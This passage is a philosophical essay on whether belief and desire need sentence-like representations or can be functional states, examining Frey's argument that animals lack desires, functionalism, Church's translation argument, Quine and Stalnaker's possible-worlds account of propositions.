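# Whether belief and desire require sentence-like representations or can be functional states

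## What belief and desire are, and what "sentence-like" can mean

Belief and desire are the states of mind that people cite most often to explain why someone did something. To believe something, in the philosophers' sense, is to take it to be true, and to desire something is to want it to be so. Philosophers disagree about what a creature needs to be in either state. Some hold that every belief involves a sentence, either one in a spoken language that the believer accepts as true or an unspoken one in the brain. Others hold that a belief is a functional state, roughly one that counts as a belief because of what causes it and what it does, whatever it is made of. The disagreement matters for infants and animals, which do not speak, and now for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce sentences but may or may not believe any of them.

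### Attitude and content

Sydney walks to the refrigerator and takes out a beer because she wants one and thinks there is one inside. Explaining her action requires both the desire and the belief. If she had wanted a beer but believed the refrigerator was empty, she might have gone to the shop, and if she had believed the beer was there but not wanted it, she would have stayed on the couch. The example comes from the article on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Stephen Stich's *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979) uses a fuller version, in which a man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator and some hours later, eating salty potato chips, goes to get one.

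Philosophers call beliefs and desires *propositional attitudes*, meaning mental states directed at something that a "that" clause can state. In "Sydney believes that there is beer in the refrigerator", the "that" clause gives the content of her state, and believing is the attitude. Content and attitude can vary independently. Her roommate may hope, doubt or fear that there is beer in the refrigerator, and Sydney believes thousands of other things. Desires fit the pattern a little less naturally, since people say "she wants a beer" and rarely "she wants it to be the case that she has a beer", but philosophers usually have the longer form in mind.

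Predicting behavior requires knowing both the attitude and its content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that an AI system believing that a war has occurred is very different from its having a war as its goal, though the content is the same.

Sydney can believe the beer is there without thinking about it, even while she is asleep. Philosophers call such a belief *standing* or *dispositional*, and call it *occurrent* while she is thinking about it. So a report of what someone believes seldom describes words running through her head at that moment.

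### Direction of fit

Suppose Sydney opens the refrigerator and finds no beer. Her belief that there was some was mistaken, and she normally gives it up at once. Her desire for a beer was not mistaken in that way, so she still wants one and may go out to get it. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. A belief should match the world, while a desire moves its owner to make the world match it. Beliefs are therefore true or false, and desires are satisfied or unsatisfied.

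Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists could contain exactly the same words, but if the purchases don't match the man's list, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if they don't match the detective's, the mistake is in the record.

Turning this picture into a definition is harder. Michael Smith tried to do so in causal terms. On his account, someone who believes that a door is shut tends to lose the belief once the door looks open to her, while someone who wants the door shut tends to go on wanting it and is disposed to shut it. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) gave counterexamples for both belief and desire. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the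 road is dry. Smith could restrict his account to perceptions that the driver takes to be accurate, but taking a perception to be accurate is already a belief, so the definition would be circular. Sue, a fair-weather fan, really wants the 49ers to win, but stops wanting it once she sees them losing.

Other philosophers have read direction of fit as a rule that people ought to hold a belief only if it is true, but may hold a desire that the world does not yet satisfy. Sobel and Copp answered that this rule assumes the difference between being true and being satisfied, which it was supposed to explain. Their objections seem right against direction of fit as a definition. They are much weaker against it as a description of how beliefs and desires typically differ, as in the case of Sydney in front of her empty refrigerator.

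According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory ties desire to action. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This is too broad, because it implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. The usual fix is to define desiring something as being disposed to do whatever one *believes* is likely to bring it about. Since this definition includes belief, a creature without beliefs could have no desires. Some rival theories avoid this consequence because they don't mention belief. One identifies desire with a disposition to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to be so, and another with a way of using representations to drive learning by reward.

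### Sentences, propositions and representations

People who have no language in common can still believe the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who believed that the earth moves and might have said "La terra si muove". The Italian sentence and its English translation express the same *proposition*, which is true or false whatever the language. The classical view, which Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell worked out, explains how speakers of different languages can share a belief by treating belief as a relation between a person and a proposition.

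Frege placed propositions outside both the mind and the physical world. Most philosophers think such things cannot cause anything, and by 1918 Russell was dismissing them as "curious shadowy things". Something in Sydney, not a Fregean proposition, got her off the couch. The usual candidate is a *mental representation*, an item in her mind or brain that stands for the beer's being in the refrigerator. Unlike a Fregean proposition, it exists at a particular time and can have effects. Representationalism about belief is the view that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right part in one's thinking and acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this picture.

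A representation can be built like a map instead of a sentence, and several philosophers have proposed that beliefs are more like maps. If someone redraws a mountain farther north on a map, its position relative to everything else changes too. If she stores sentences instead and changes "the mountain is 15 km north of the river" to "the mountain is 20 km north of the river", her other sentences stay the same, and she has to work out the consequences one by one. People seem to update many beliefs at once without effort, which favors the map view. But a map cannot easily leave open the number and shape of the lakes, as the sentence "there are some lakes east of the mountain" does. A single map also has trouble accommodating the inconsistent beliefs that people hold.

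A "that" clause can report the content of a map, so our use of sentences to report beliefs is no evidence that beliefs are made of sentences. Chalmers gives the simple example of a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has a temperature of 70 as its goal. He doubts that a thermostat has beliefs in the ordinary sense, but we can easily state the content of its condition in English, even though the thermostat contains no English.

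### Three demands that are easy to confuse

When a philosopher claims that belief requires something like a sentence, the claim may be any of three.

The claim that belief requires sentence-like representations may mean that a believer must know a language. On the sentential view, what a person believes is a sentence of a public language such as English, and believing it means holding it true. R. G. Frey held this view, which implies that a creature without language has no beliefs.

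The requirement may instead be that the believer have an inner representation with sentence-like structure, whose parts can recombine as words do. Jerry Fodor called the system of such representations a *language of thought*. Nobody speaks it, and a creature could have it without having any public language. A monkey, for example, might use such an inner code to represent that there is food behind a screen.

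"Sentence-like" can also mean that an observer must be able to state in a sentence what the creature believes. Suppose a dog looks up into a tree, and its owner says that Fido believes the cat is up there. Donald Davidson pointed out that one could just as well say that Fido believes the small furry object is up there, or that the cat is in the tallest thing in the yard, and that nothing a speechless animal does seems to settle which report is right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, some critics took Davidson to infer that Fido therefore has no thoughts, and objected that failing to establish what an animal thinks does not establish that it thinks nothing. Davidson denied making this inference and said he meant the point to shake our confidence in such reports.

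Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee meeting another. The thermostat's condition is easy to state, though it has neither a public language nor, presumably, an inner one. Stich imagined the reverse case, in which a far-future scientist explains to her students a theory radically unlike anything now known. She speaks a language and holds its sentences true, but we could not say what she believes.

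Specialists also conflate the demands. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, list Stich's 1979 paper among those arguing that animals' lack of language shows that they have neither a language of thought nor beliefs. But Stich's argument against animal beliefs in that paper rests on our inability to say what animals believe. He also gave an argument in favor of animal beliefs that he thought equally serious, and concluded that the question has no definite answer.

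### What a functional state is

The functional approach is easiest to see in something that has no mind. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, the philosopher David Lewis (1966) considered what it is for a combination lock on a bicycle chain to be unlocked. He defined this state by its causes and effects. Setting the combination typically causes the lock to be unlocked, and being unlocked typically causes it to open when someone pulls gently. A person who knows this can tell whether the lock is unlocked without seeing inside. If she takes it apart, she may find that setting the combination lines up slots in a row of discs, which lets the lock open at a gentle pull. Lewis concluded that, for these locks, being unlocked *is* having the slots aligned, but a lock with a different mechanism could be unlocked without aligned slots.

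Being unlocked is a functional state, which means that it is identified by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. The pattern of causes and effects is its *causal role*. A cube is a cube because of its shape, whereas a hard drive is a hard drive because it stores and returns data for a computer in the right way. It may be plastic or steel, and may use magnetic tape or lasers.

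Lewis was writing about experiences, but functionalists treat beliefs the same way. Sydney's belief is whatever state is typically caused by seeing beer go into the refrigerator and, together with a desire for beer, typically causes her to fetch it. Unlike the lock's role, this one includes another mental state, because the belief alone wouldn't lead Sydney to fetch the beer. Lewis thought mental states could be defined partly by one another, provided that together they connect in the right way to sensory input and behavior. That may also be the best reply to the circularity that Sobel and Copp found in Smith's account, since a functionalist can define belief and desire together without defining either one first.

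### Why a belief can be both

This account leaves open what fills the role of a belief. In Sydney it might be a map, a sentence, or a pattern of activity in a network of cells with no sentence-like parts. In a 1983 chapter called *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich distinguished two claims made in theories of mental sentences. One is that a belief must play a certain causal role, and the other is that it is a sentence inscribed in the brain. A theorist can hold both claims, as Fodor did.

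Stich thought that everyday psychology includes only the claim about causal role and the idea that beliefs have recurring parts. For example, someone's concept of water is part of her belief that water is H₂O, her belief about what fills Lake Michigan and her desire for a glass of water. Recurring parts alone don't make a sentence, but Stich suspected that the metaphor of inner sentences, once spelled out, might mean little more than this.

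*The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), a conference abstract, sets two tests for belief in other species: some of the animal's representations must have language-like structure, and the animal must form, store and update them much as humans do. The author finds reasonable evidence of both in several species that do not speak. The author concedes that using humans as the standard would miss a creature whose beliefs work differently, but defends the method as a starting point because humans are the believers we understand best.

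Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, doubt that a causal role alone can make a state represent anything. They think that what a state represents depends partly on its history, meaning what evolution or learning shaped it to do, and two states with the same causal role today could have different histories. A functionalist can reply that remote history doesn't matter, or that it counts among a state's typical causes. Neither reply depends on whether the representation is a sentence or a map.

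Whether the functional view conflicts with a sentence-like one depends on what "sentence-like" means. It conflicts with the sentential view, which denies beliefs to a speechless creature even if its inner states function as beliefs do. It conflicts with the language of thought view only if inner sentences are supposed to be required for belief, rather than one way of having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief offers a test case. An alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, but nobody knows what is inside his head. Someone who would say without further inquiry that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points is treating inner structure as at most a means to belief, while someone who would first want to look inside his head is treating it as a requirement.

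### Why the question arose over animals

These distinctions became urgent in the 1970s, when an argument about animal rights came to depend on what belief requires. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, proposed that only a being with interests can have rights, since a being without them has no good of its own to protect. He held that interests are made out of desires and aims, which presuppose "something like belief, or cognitive awareness". A creature that wants one thing as a means to another must at least expect the one to lead to the other. Feinberg thought the higher animals have interests but cars and trees do not, even though a car needs gas and oil. The next year Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation*, which rested the case for animals on the equal consideration of interests. An "avalanche" of writing on animal rights followed, in a phrase that *Against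 Animal Liberation* quotes. Frey then used Feinberg's conditions to argue against animal rights. As Persson (1983) summarizes his position, wanting presupposes believing, and believing presupposes a capacity for language. If both steps hold, a dog, which lacks that capacity, has no desires and hence, on Feinberg's principle, no interests and no rights.

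## Frey's argument that animals have no desires because they have no beliefs

Frey published this argument in a 1979 article, "Rights, Interests, Desires and Beliefs", and expanded it the next year in his book *Interests and Rights*. He was answering an older argument by the German philosopher Leonard Nelson. On that argument, all and only beings with interests have rights, and since animals have interests, they have rights too. According to Humphreys (2011), in *Rights, Interests and Moral Standing*, Frey thought that nobody had established that animals have either. His case against animal interests rests on five premises:

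1. To have an interest in something, in the sense that matters for rights, a creature must be able to want it. Needing it is not enough.
2. To want something, a creature must believe that it lacks it.
3. To believe something is to believe that a sentence is true.
4. A creature without language cannot believe that a sentence is true.
5. Animals have no language.

The conclusion follows from these premises, so anyone who thinks a dog wants its dinner has to reject at least one of them. The premises about sentences face the objection that people with no language in common can believe the same thing. But the argument also has an earlier problem, in what it assumes about wanting something, that arises before the premises about sentences.

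### Needs and desires

Frey argued that a dog can need water without having an interest in it, just as a tractor needs oil. Oil is good for a tractor in the sense that it keeps the tractor working, but nobody concludes that the tractor has interests. Horsthemke (1985), in *Animal Rights*, explains that by needs Frey meant the conditions of a thing's survival or normal functioning. Plants and cars have needs of this kind, which don't require a mind.

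The philosopher H. J. McCloskey had denied that animals have interests. Tom Regan, who later wrote *The Case for Animal Rights*, had replied that something can be in an animal's interest simply because it contributes to the animal's well-being. Frey objected that by Regan's standard, oil is in a tractor's interest.

Feinberg had already distinguished two senses of "need". Saying that a thing needs something may mean only that it cannot reach a goal or perform a function without it, or it may mean that going without would be bad for the thing itself. Feinberg thought that only a being with interests can have needs of the second kind. This distinction supports Frey's claim that needing something, in the way a tractor needs oil, does not establish an interest in it, but it does not show that only a desire can. A dog without water suffers, unlike a tractor without oil, and that seems to be a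 reason to say that thirst is bad for the dog, even if it turned out that the dog had no desires.

### What Frey accepted about animals

Frey accepted that animals can suffer. *R. G. Frey on Animal Suffering* (KBJ, 2008), a blog post, reproduces a passage from his 1980 book in which he complained that Singer, Regan and others had attacked him for a view he did not hold, that farmers can raise animals in factory conditions without making them suffer because animals lack language. "Animals can suffer, which they could not unless they were conscious", he wrote. He thought they lack "reflective awareness", by which he meant the ability to see one's experiences and actions as one's own.

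KBJ objects that this lack has little to do with rights. It may show that animals are not responsible for what they do, but hardly anyone thought they were. People can wrong a child who cannot yet do wrong, and KBJ thinks they can wrong an animal too. In KBJ's view, an animal's most important right is not to be made to suffer.

Horsthemke found the parallel between Frey and Descartes striking, since Descartes described animals as natural automata and, as Horsthemke reads him, denied them even sensations. On that point the comparison is unfair, because Frey thought that a dog with a broken paw is in pain. But if animals have no desires, a dog that whimpers and keeps its weight off the broken paw is in pain and yet does not want the pain to stop. Stich, in his sketch of the everyday psychology that people apply to one another and to animals, says that organisms generally have a strong desire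 to escape painful stimuli. Someone might agree with Frey that a dog has no beliefs about next Tuesday and still find it very hard to accept that a dog never wants to be out of pain.

### Must one believe that one lacks what one wants?

Frey gave the example of a rare-book collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible. He traced this desire to the collector's belief that his collection doesn't contain one. If the collector thought he already had a copy, he would not want another to fill the gap. Frey took this to be the belief that the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" is true.

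Frey then considered the statement "the cat believes that the door is locked". On his account, this means that the cat believes the sentence "The door is locked" to be true, and he saw no reason to think that cats have beliefs about sentences. He also argued for the same conclusion on the grounds that a believer must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones. But a lack of beliefs rules out desires only if desires depend on beliefs, as Frey had argued from the example of the collector. If the collector's desire is not typical of desires in general, the cat might want to go out whether or not it believes anything about the door.

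The collector does seem to want the Bible because of what he believes about his collection, but his case supports less than Frey needs. Frey's evidence is that the desire would go away if the collector came to believe he had a copy. This shows that the desire is incompatible with believing he has one, but Frey's premise is that the desire requires believing he lacks one. A creature with no belief either way could have a desire that would go away if it came to believe it had what it wanted, and it would still lack the belief that Frey's premise requires.

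People can be in this position too. Suppose the collector inherits crates of books and has not opened them. He wants there to be a Gutenberg Bible inside but has no idea whether there is. If he finds one, he will want to keep it without believing that he lacks it. Frey could exclude the desire to keep the book by restricting his premise to desires to *get* something. He would still need a reason to think that every such desire involves believing that one lacks the thing, as in the original Bible example.

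Hunger is the obvious counterexample. In Stich's sketch, deprivation is one of several ways desires can arise. An organism that goes without food comes to want it, and generally wants it more the longer it goes without. Stich does not mention any belief about lacking food, and it is hard to see what such a belief would contribute. A woman absorbed in her work may find that she wants something to eat before it has occurred to her that she missed lunch. If she then comes to believe that she has not eaten, her desire for food may well have led to that belief.

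Beliefs come into Stich's account when one desire gives rise to another. A dog that wants something to eat, and believes that there is a meaty bone in a certain place, will come to want to go to that place. The collector likewise wants a Gutenberg Bible because he wants a complete collection and believes that his lacks one. Frey treated this kind of desire, which comes from another desire and a belief, as the model for all desires. They cannot all fit that model, because if every desire came from a prior desire together with a belief, nobody could ever have started wanting anything.

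### Longings without beliefs

Feinberg also made desire depend on belief, but on different beliefs. He described a creature that wants one thing as a means to another, and a creature that is looking for anything of a certain kind and takes a particular thing to be of that kind. Neither creature needs to believe that it lacks anything.

He then considered a creature that came into existence "wound up" to pursue some end, with no beliefs involved. He thought this propensity would not count as a desire, because "mere brute longings unmediated by beliefs" would be "longings for one knows not what". He left open whether such longings might be a primitive form of consciousness, but held that they are altogether different from what people mean by desire, especially when talking about human beings.

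Feinberg's view that wanting involves some grasp of what one is after is more plausible than Frey's. Caged migratory birds hop and flutter through the night in the season when they would normally migrate. If a young bird has no idea of a destination and would not recognize anything as what it was after, saying that it wants to fly south seems to overstate its condition. A hungry dog that has found a bone by smell, by contrast, treats the bone as food, ignores the stone beside it, and stops looking once it has eaten. It wants something, and in some sense it can tell what. The dog is therefore a counterexample to the claim that whoever wants something must believe that she lacks it, but it is consistent with Feinberg's view.

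Frey could replace his own premise with Feinberg's, that a creature cannot want a thing without some belief about it or about how to get it. He would then argue that every belief is a belief that a sentence is true, and that a dog therefore wants nothing. This version of his argument is better because it avoids the problem about hunger and the conclusion still follows.

Feinberg's premise is plausible only because he counted even a "brute expectation" as a primitive correlate of belief. A dog following a scent to a bone surely expects something at the end of the trail, and doesn't need a sentence to do so. Frey meant something much more demanding by belief. In his sense of the word, Feinberg's premise implies that the dog cannot want the bone unless it holds some sentence about the bone to be true, and Feinberg gave no reason to accept that. Even his weaker premise is incompatible with theories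 of desire that make no mention of belief, such as the one based on learning by reward.

A defender of Frey may say that the dog's needs, and the drives that go with them, can explain its behavior without desires. Horsthemke replies that reflexes and drives don't explain enough, and that understanding what an animal does often requires mentioning what it expects and wants. Frey also observed that a dog wags its tail in completely different circumstances, so the wagging does not reveal any particular belief. Horsthemke answers that one has to consider the context. A dog may wag its tail at a familiar voice and again at the smell of food, but it expects something different each time.

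Horsthemke's argument is stronger, since no one would try to work out what a person believes from a single gesture either. If the dog runs to the door in one case and to its bowl in the other, we can see the difference. But this won't persuade someone who has already decided that believing means holding a sentence true, because running to a bowl is not evidence of that. Frey also called guesses about the subjective states of other species "positively hazardous". That is a reason to be cautious about saying what a dog wants, but it is far from showing that the dog wants nothing.

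### The dilemma about simple desires

Frey saw that someone might credit animals with "simple desires" that involve no belief, such as a dog's simply wanting a bone. He asked whether the dog is aware of wanting it.

If the dog is not aware of wanting the bone, then presumably all of its desires are unconscious. People have unconscious desires too, but Frey thought we can make sense of these only because people also have conscious ones. He could not see what would be left of the idea of desire in a creature that was never conscious of wanting anything. If the dog is aware of wanting the bone, then it must be aware of itself as wanting something, which takes the self-consciousness that Frey thought animals lack. He concluded that the appeal to simple desires fails either way.

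Frey's own view of pain shows why the dilemma fails. If being aware of pain means reflecting on it as one's own, Frey has to say that a dog with a broken paw is not aware of its pain. Yet he did not conclude that the pain is unconscious or that it isn't really pain. He held that an animal can consciously suffer without reflecting on its suffering. He would need some reason why an animal cannot also consciously want a bone without reflecting on its wanting.

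Frey might have said that pain is only a sensation, whereas a desire is always *for* something. That is true, but it means the dog must be aware of the bone, not of its desire. A woman running for a bus is thinking about the bus. She need not be thinking about herself as someone who wants to catch it, and her desire is hardly unconscious in any puzzling sense. Frey could insist that being aware of the bone as something to get already involves believing a sentence, but then he would be relying on his account of belief again, and the dilemma would add nothing to that account.

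Unconscious desires are also less problematic than Frey supposed. He may be right that people come to understand them through conscious ones, but it doesn't follow that a creature must have conscious desires to have unconscious ones. Similarly, people came to understand invisible light through visible light, but an object can give off only invisible light.

Carruthers, in *Sympathy and subjectivity*, argues that such desires could even matter morally. On some accounts of consciousness, animals' mental states have no felt quality. Carruthers holds that animals could still be proper objects of sympathy, because the most basic kind of mental harm is the thwarting of a desire rather than an unpleasant feeling. He does little to defend his starting assumptions about consciousness and value, and many people will doubt that a frustration nobody feels can be a harm. But they can accept that the desire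 exists, which Frey's dilemma was supposed to rule out.

### Infants

Frey's reasoning about belief applies to any creature without language. A baby who has not yet learned to talk cannot hold a sentence true, so on his account it has no beliefs or desires. Frey accepted this, and mentioned infants along with the cat as creatures he saw no reason to credit with sentences.

If having rights also requires having interests, infants would have no rights. This is an instance of the argument from marginal cases, on which any test strict enough to exclude all animals will exclude some humans too. In a later handbook chapter, *Animals*, Frey (2003) treated that argument as one of three main issues about the value of animals, and took the ultimate dispute to be how the value of animal lives compares with that of human lives.

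The moral consequence is unwelcome, but it does not show that Frey was wrong about what infants believe and want. One could accept that infants have no desires and conclude that rights don't depend on desires. Horsthemke objects more directly that nobody can adequately explain what young children do without mentioning their desires, emotions and beliefs, and that it is difficult to see how a child could learn to connect words with things without already having beliefs. He raises the same problem about adults who lack linguistic competence.

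Frey could reply that we describe babies this way only out of habit, and that needs and drives would explain their behavior just as well. That reply becomes harder to maintain as the child starts to talk. At nine months a girl reaches for her bottle, cries when her father moves it away and settles once she has it. Some months later she does all of this and also says "bottle". Frey's view implies that she could not have wanted the bottle at nine months, even though learning the word has barely changed how she goes after it.

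## Whether the object of a belief is a sentence

Frey's denial that the girl wanted her bottle at nine months depends on his premise that every belief is a belief that some sentence is true. Even if he adopts Feinberg's weaker premise about desire, he still needs this premise about belief.

### Why choose sentences

The object of a belief must be something that can be true or false. Propositions and sentences both qualify, but sentences are easier to identify because we can see and hear them and can usually tell whether we have one or two. To count propositions, philosophers would first need a standard for when two sentences mean the same thing.

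In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), Quine called propositions and their relatives "creatures of darkness". He thought nobody had a clear standard for when two sentences express the same proposition. Philosophers commonly say that they do if they are logically equivalent, meaning that logic alone guarantees that both are true or both are false. Quine found this notion of equivalence obscure. He had also proved that the corresponding standard for properties leads to a contradiction when combined with some standard logical machinery.

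Sentences can also distinguish beliefs about the same thing. In Quine's example, Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances, and believes that this man is a spy. Ralph has also seen a gray-haired man at the beach, a pillar of the community, and believes that this man is not a spy. Ralph doesn't know that both are the same man, Bernard Ortcutt. He is mistaken but has not contradicted himself, so his two beliefs cannot simply be that Ortcutt is a spy and that Ortcutt is not. The sentences "The man in the brown hat is a spy" and "The man at the beach is not a spy" distinguish the two beliefs. Spencer (1998), in *On the Metaphysics of Belief*, discusses an older example from Frege. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, but someone can believe that Hesperus is Hesperus without believing that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

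Quine therefore suggested replacing "Ralph believes that there are spies" with "Ralph believes-true 'There are spies'", which mentions a sentence rather than a proposition. Rudolf Carnap had already worked out a sentence-based analysis of belief in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), and the best-known objection to such analyses was first raised against his.

### Church's translation argument

In 1950, the logician Alonzo Church published an objection to the view that the object of a belief is a sentence. *In Defence of Sententialism* (Felappi, 2014) restates it with the report "Pierre believes that snow is white", which the sentence-based view analyses as "Pierre believes 'Snow is white'". Church's test is to translate both sentences into another language, here Italian. The report becomes "Pierre crede che la neve è bianca". The analysis becomes "Pierre crede 'Snow is white'", with the quotation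 left in English because the analysis is about those English words. An Italian who knows no English learns from the translated report what Pierre thinks about snow, but learns from the translated analysis only that he believes some English sentence. Since the Italian sentences differ in meaning, Church concluded that the English ones do too.

It is wrong to translate quoted words when the words themselves are the subject, although translators often translate other quotations, such as the dialogue in a novel. "'Snow' begins with an S" would become false if an Italian translator replaced "snow" with "neve".

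Felappi accepts Church's translations but questions what follows from them. Suppose two English speakers hear someone say "Pierre said: 'La neve è bianca'", and only one of them knows Italian. Both understand the English sentence, but only one learns what Pierre said about snow. What hearers learn from a quotation therefore depends partly on whether they understand the quoted words, and people can hardly help understanding words in their own language. That is why writers print "F***" even inside quotation marks. On a sentence-based analysis, then, we should expect an Italian who doesn't know English to learn less from the quoted English. Nathan Salmon, who defends Church, objects that Church's argument concerns what the sentences mean, not what a hearer may infer from them.

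Stephen Schiffer raised a related problem that doesn't depend on translation. Zoltan speaks only Hungarian, and someone tells him that Pierre believes the English sentence "Snow is white". If the analysis is right, Zoltan knows that Pierre believes that snow is white, though he has no idea what Pierre believes. Felappi accepts this result but argues that those who take the objects of belief to be propositions are no better off. Mary knows no physics and hears Professor Higgs say that the Standard Model rests on the existence of Higgs's boson. It seems true that Mary thinks Higgs believes this. If she can grasp the proposition merely by borrowing his words, Zoltan should be able to do the same with Pierre's. If she can't, defenders of propositions have to explain what she does think, and when that changes as she studies physics.

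The comparison is slightly unfair to Zoltan's critics. Mary knows that Higgs is talking about physics and that he thinks one thing depends on another, whereas for all Zoltan knows, Pierre's belief is about taxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* sides with Church and holds that phrases of the form "believes that so-and-so" are hard to interpret as being about sentences. That seems right as a claim about what these phrases mean.

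Frey can accept Church's argument, though. Quine granted that his version may not mean the same as the ordinary report, and claimed only that the two are always true together. Frey could likewise say that he is describing what believing *is*, whatever the word "believes" means. Water is H₂O, even though "there is water in the glass" doesn't mean the same as "there is H₂O in the glass". Church's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to an analysis of belief reports than to Frey's premise.

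### Sharing a belief across languages

Galileo and an English astronomer surely agree that the earth moves, but if each believes only that a sentence of their own language is true, they believe different things.

Carnap's answer, as Church (1954) reports in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, was that two sentences express the same belief if and only if they are "intensionally isomorphic". Roughly, they must be built up in the same way from parts that match in meaning. "La terra si muove" and "The earth moves" plausibly meet this condition, so the two astronomers share a belief.

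This answer relies on sameness of meaning, but the reason for preferring sentences was that we have no clear standard for when two sentences mean the same thing. Someone who groups sentences by meaning, and says that people share a belief when their sentences fall into the same group, is using the groups as propositions, and these groups are just as unclear as the standard used to form them.

If no two sentences could express the same belief, there would be too many beliefs. *A Sentential Theory* (1992) lists among the usual criticisms that sentence-based theories are too restrictive about which expressions can replace each other. Church thought that if Jones believes that lawyers are wealthy, he must also believe that attorneys are wealthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates his reasoning with an imaginary language that has only one word, "shmoyer", for both "lawyer" and "attorney". A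 speaker of that language would translate "Jones believes that lawyers are wealthy" and "Jones believes that attorneys are wealthy" identically, so one report could not be true and the other false. If Jones hesitates over "attorneys are wealthy", Church would say that he doubts only what the word means. Not everyone agrees with Church, but Ralph's two sentences about Ortcutt clearly express different beliefs and Jones's may not, so a difference in wording is at best a rough guide to a difference in belief.

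Quine also dealt with Galileo by letting the person making the report supply the sentence. We can say in English that Galileo believed-true "The earth moves", though he spoke Italian. Quine added that the believer need not speak the language of the quotation, "or any language". He was willing to describe a mouse that fears a cat as "fearing true" a certain English sentence. He admitted that this is unnatural but denied that it is wrong, and compared it to describing a prehistoric ocean current as clockwise. In later work he explained such reports by empathy, with the speaker putting herself in the creature's place and saying what would come naturally to her there.

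Quine, who gave the best reasons for preferring sentences to propositions, thought that animals could have beliefs. To deny this, Frey had to add that the believer must understand the sentence and accept it as true. Sentences are easier to count than propositions and better at separating Ralph's beliefs, but neither advantage supports Frey's addition.

### Learning a first language

In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Regan argued, as Horsthemke did later, that a child could not learn a first language unless she already had beliefs. When her father holds up her bottle and says "bottle", she has to believe he is naming the bottle, not his hand or the act of lifting. She also has to remember this the next time she hears the word. So if she needed a language before she could have beliefs, she could never learn her first language.

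Warren, in *Difficulties with the Strong Animal Rights Position*, rejected Regan's view that most mammals have rights as strong as ours, but considered his reply to philosophers such as Frey one of the strongest parts of his book. Frey was not persuaded, and wrote in a 2011 comment on the National Humanities Center's website that he had dealt with Regan's criticisms in his papers on animal experimentation.

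A defender of Frey can say that a child's first words are trained responses. Her father smiles when she makes the right sound with the bottle in view, so she makes it more often. She can do this without any belief about what the word means, just as a parrot can say "hello" without one. As she acquires more of these habits and learns to combine words, she comes to understand sentences, and only then starts to believe things. This account isn't circular, so Regan has not shown that Frey's view is impossible.

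But simple habits of this kind don't explain enough. Suppose the girl is looking at her ball when her father, who is looking out of the window, says "dog". If she linked the word to whatever was in front of her, she would take it to be a name for the ball. If she instead looks up to see what he is looking at, and attaches the word to that, she is keeping track of what he is talking about. Frey's defender can call this a more complicated habit, but it would have to change with the evidence, work together with what the girl wants, and carry over to new situations. The only thing such a habit clearly lacks is a sentence, and it is hard to see why that would stop it from being a belief.

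Fodor used a similar argument to conclude that children must think in an inner code before they can speak. That conclusion wouldn't support Frey either, because a dog could also have such a code.

### The regress

According to Frey, to believe that the door is locked is to believe that the sentence "The door is locked" is true. But believing that a sentence is true is itself a belief, so on his account it must be the belief that a longer sentence, "The sentence 'The door is locked' is true", is true. That belief requires a still longer sentence, and so on. The account therefore never explains what it is to believe anything, because it always explains one belief in terms of another.

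Frey can stop this regress by treating *holding true* as a basic attitude toward a sentence. Someone who holds "The door is locked" true then has no additional belief about the sentence. Quine's hyphen in "believes-true" serves the same purpose.

A further regress arises because people can hold a sentence true without understanding it. Zoltan might hold "Snow is white" true only because an English friend assures him that it is. To believe that snow is white, he must also understand the sentence. If understanding a sentence consists in having a belief about what it means, then Zoltan must hold true a second sentence that says what the first one means. He must understand that sentence too, which requires a third, and so on.

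The way out is to say that understanding is an ability. A woman who understands "The door is locked" can tell a locked door from an unlocked one, and looks for the key when someone says the sentence to her. This seems correct, but then her understanding depends on skills that do not consist in holding sentences true. A dog may share some of these skills. If it pushes at the kitchen door without success, it may go around to the front. Frey could insist that such skills amount to belief only when the creature also has a sentence, but that would repeat his premise without defending it.

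A more technical problem comes from sentences that refer to themselves. *A Sentential Theory* mentions it as a standard objection to treating belief as a property of sentences, and cites work by Richard Montague and David Kaplan. Consider the sentence "Nobody knows that this sentence is true". If somebody knew it, it would be true, so nobody would know it. Hence nobody knows it. But that is what the sentence states, so we have apparently proved it, and therefore know it. Similar paradoxes arise for belief if we assume that believers are ideally rational. These paradoxes are a serious problem for a formal theory, but "This sentence is not true" creates the same kind of problem for truth, and logicians deal with it by restricting how "true" applies. They could restrict "knows" and "believes-true" in the same way.

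### Propositions as sets of situations

Robert Stalnaker developed an alternative that doesn't involve sentences, most fully in his book *Inquiry* (1984). He identified a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true. Philosophers usually call these situations "possible worlds", meaning complete ways things could be. For a simple example with only two varying details, suppose a dog is in the garden, the kitchen door may or may not be locked, and the dog's master may or may not be home.

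| Situation | Kitchen door | Master |
|---|---|---|
| A | locked | home |
| B | locked | out |
| C | unlocked | home |
| D | unlocked | out |

The proposition that the door is locked is the set {A, B}, and the proposition that the master is home is {A, C}. The proposition that both are true is the intersection of these sets, {A}, and the proposition that at least one is true is their union, {A, B, C}. Four situations yield sixteen sets in all, including the empty set, which is true in no situation, and the full set, which is true in every one. None of these sets contains a word of English or Italian, so people who speak different languages can believe the same proposition.

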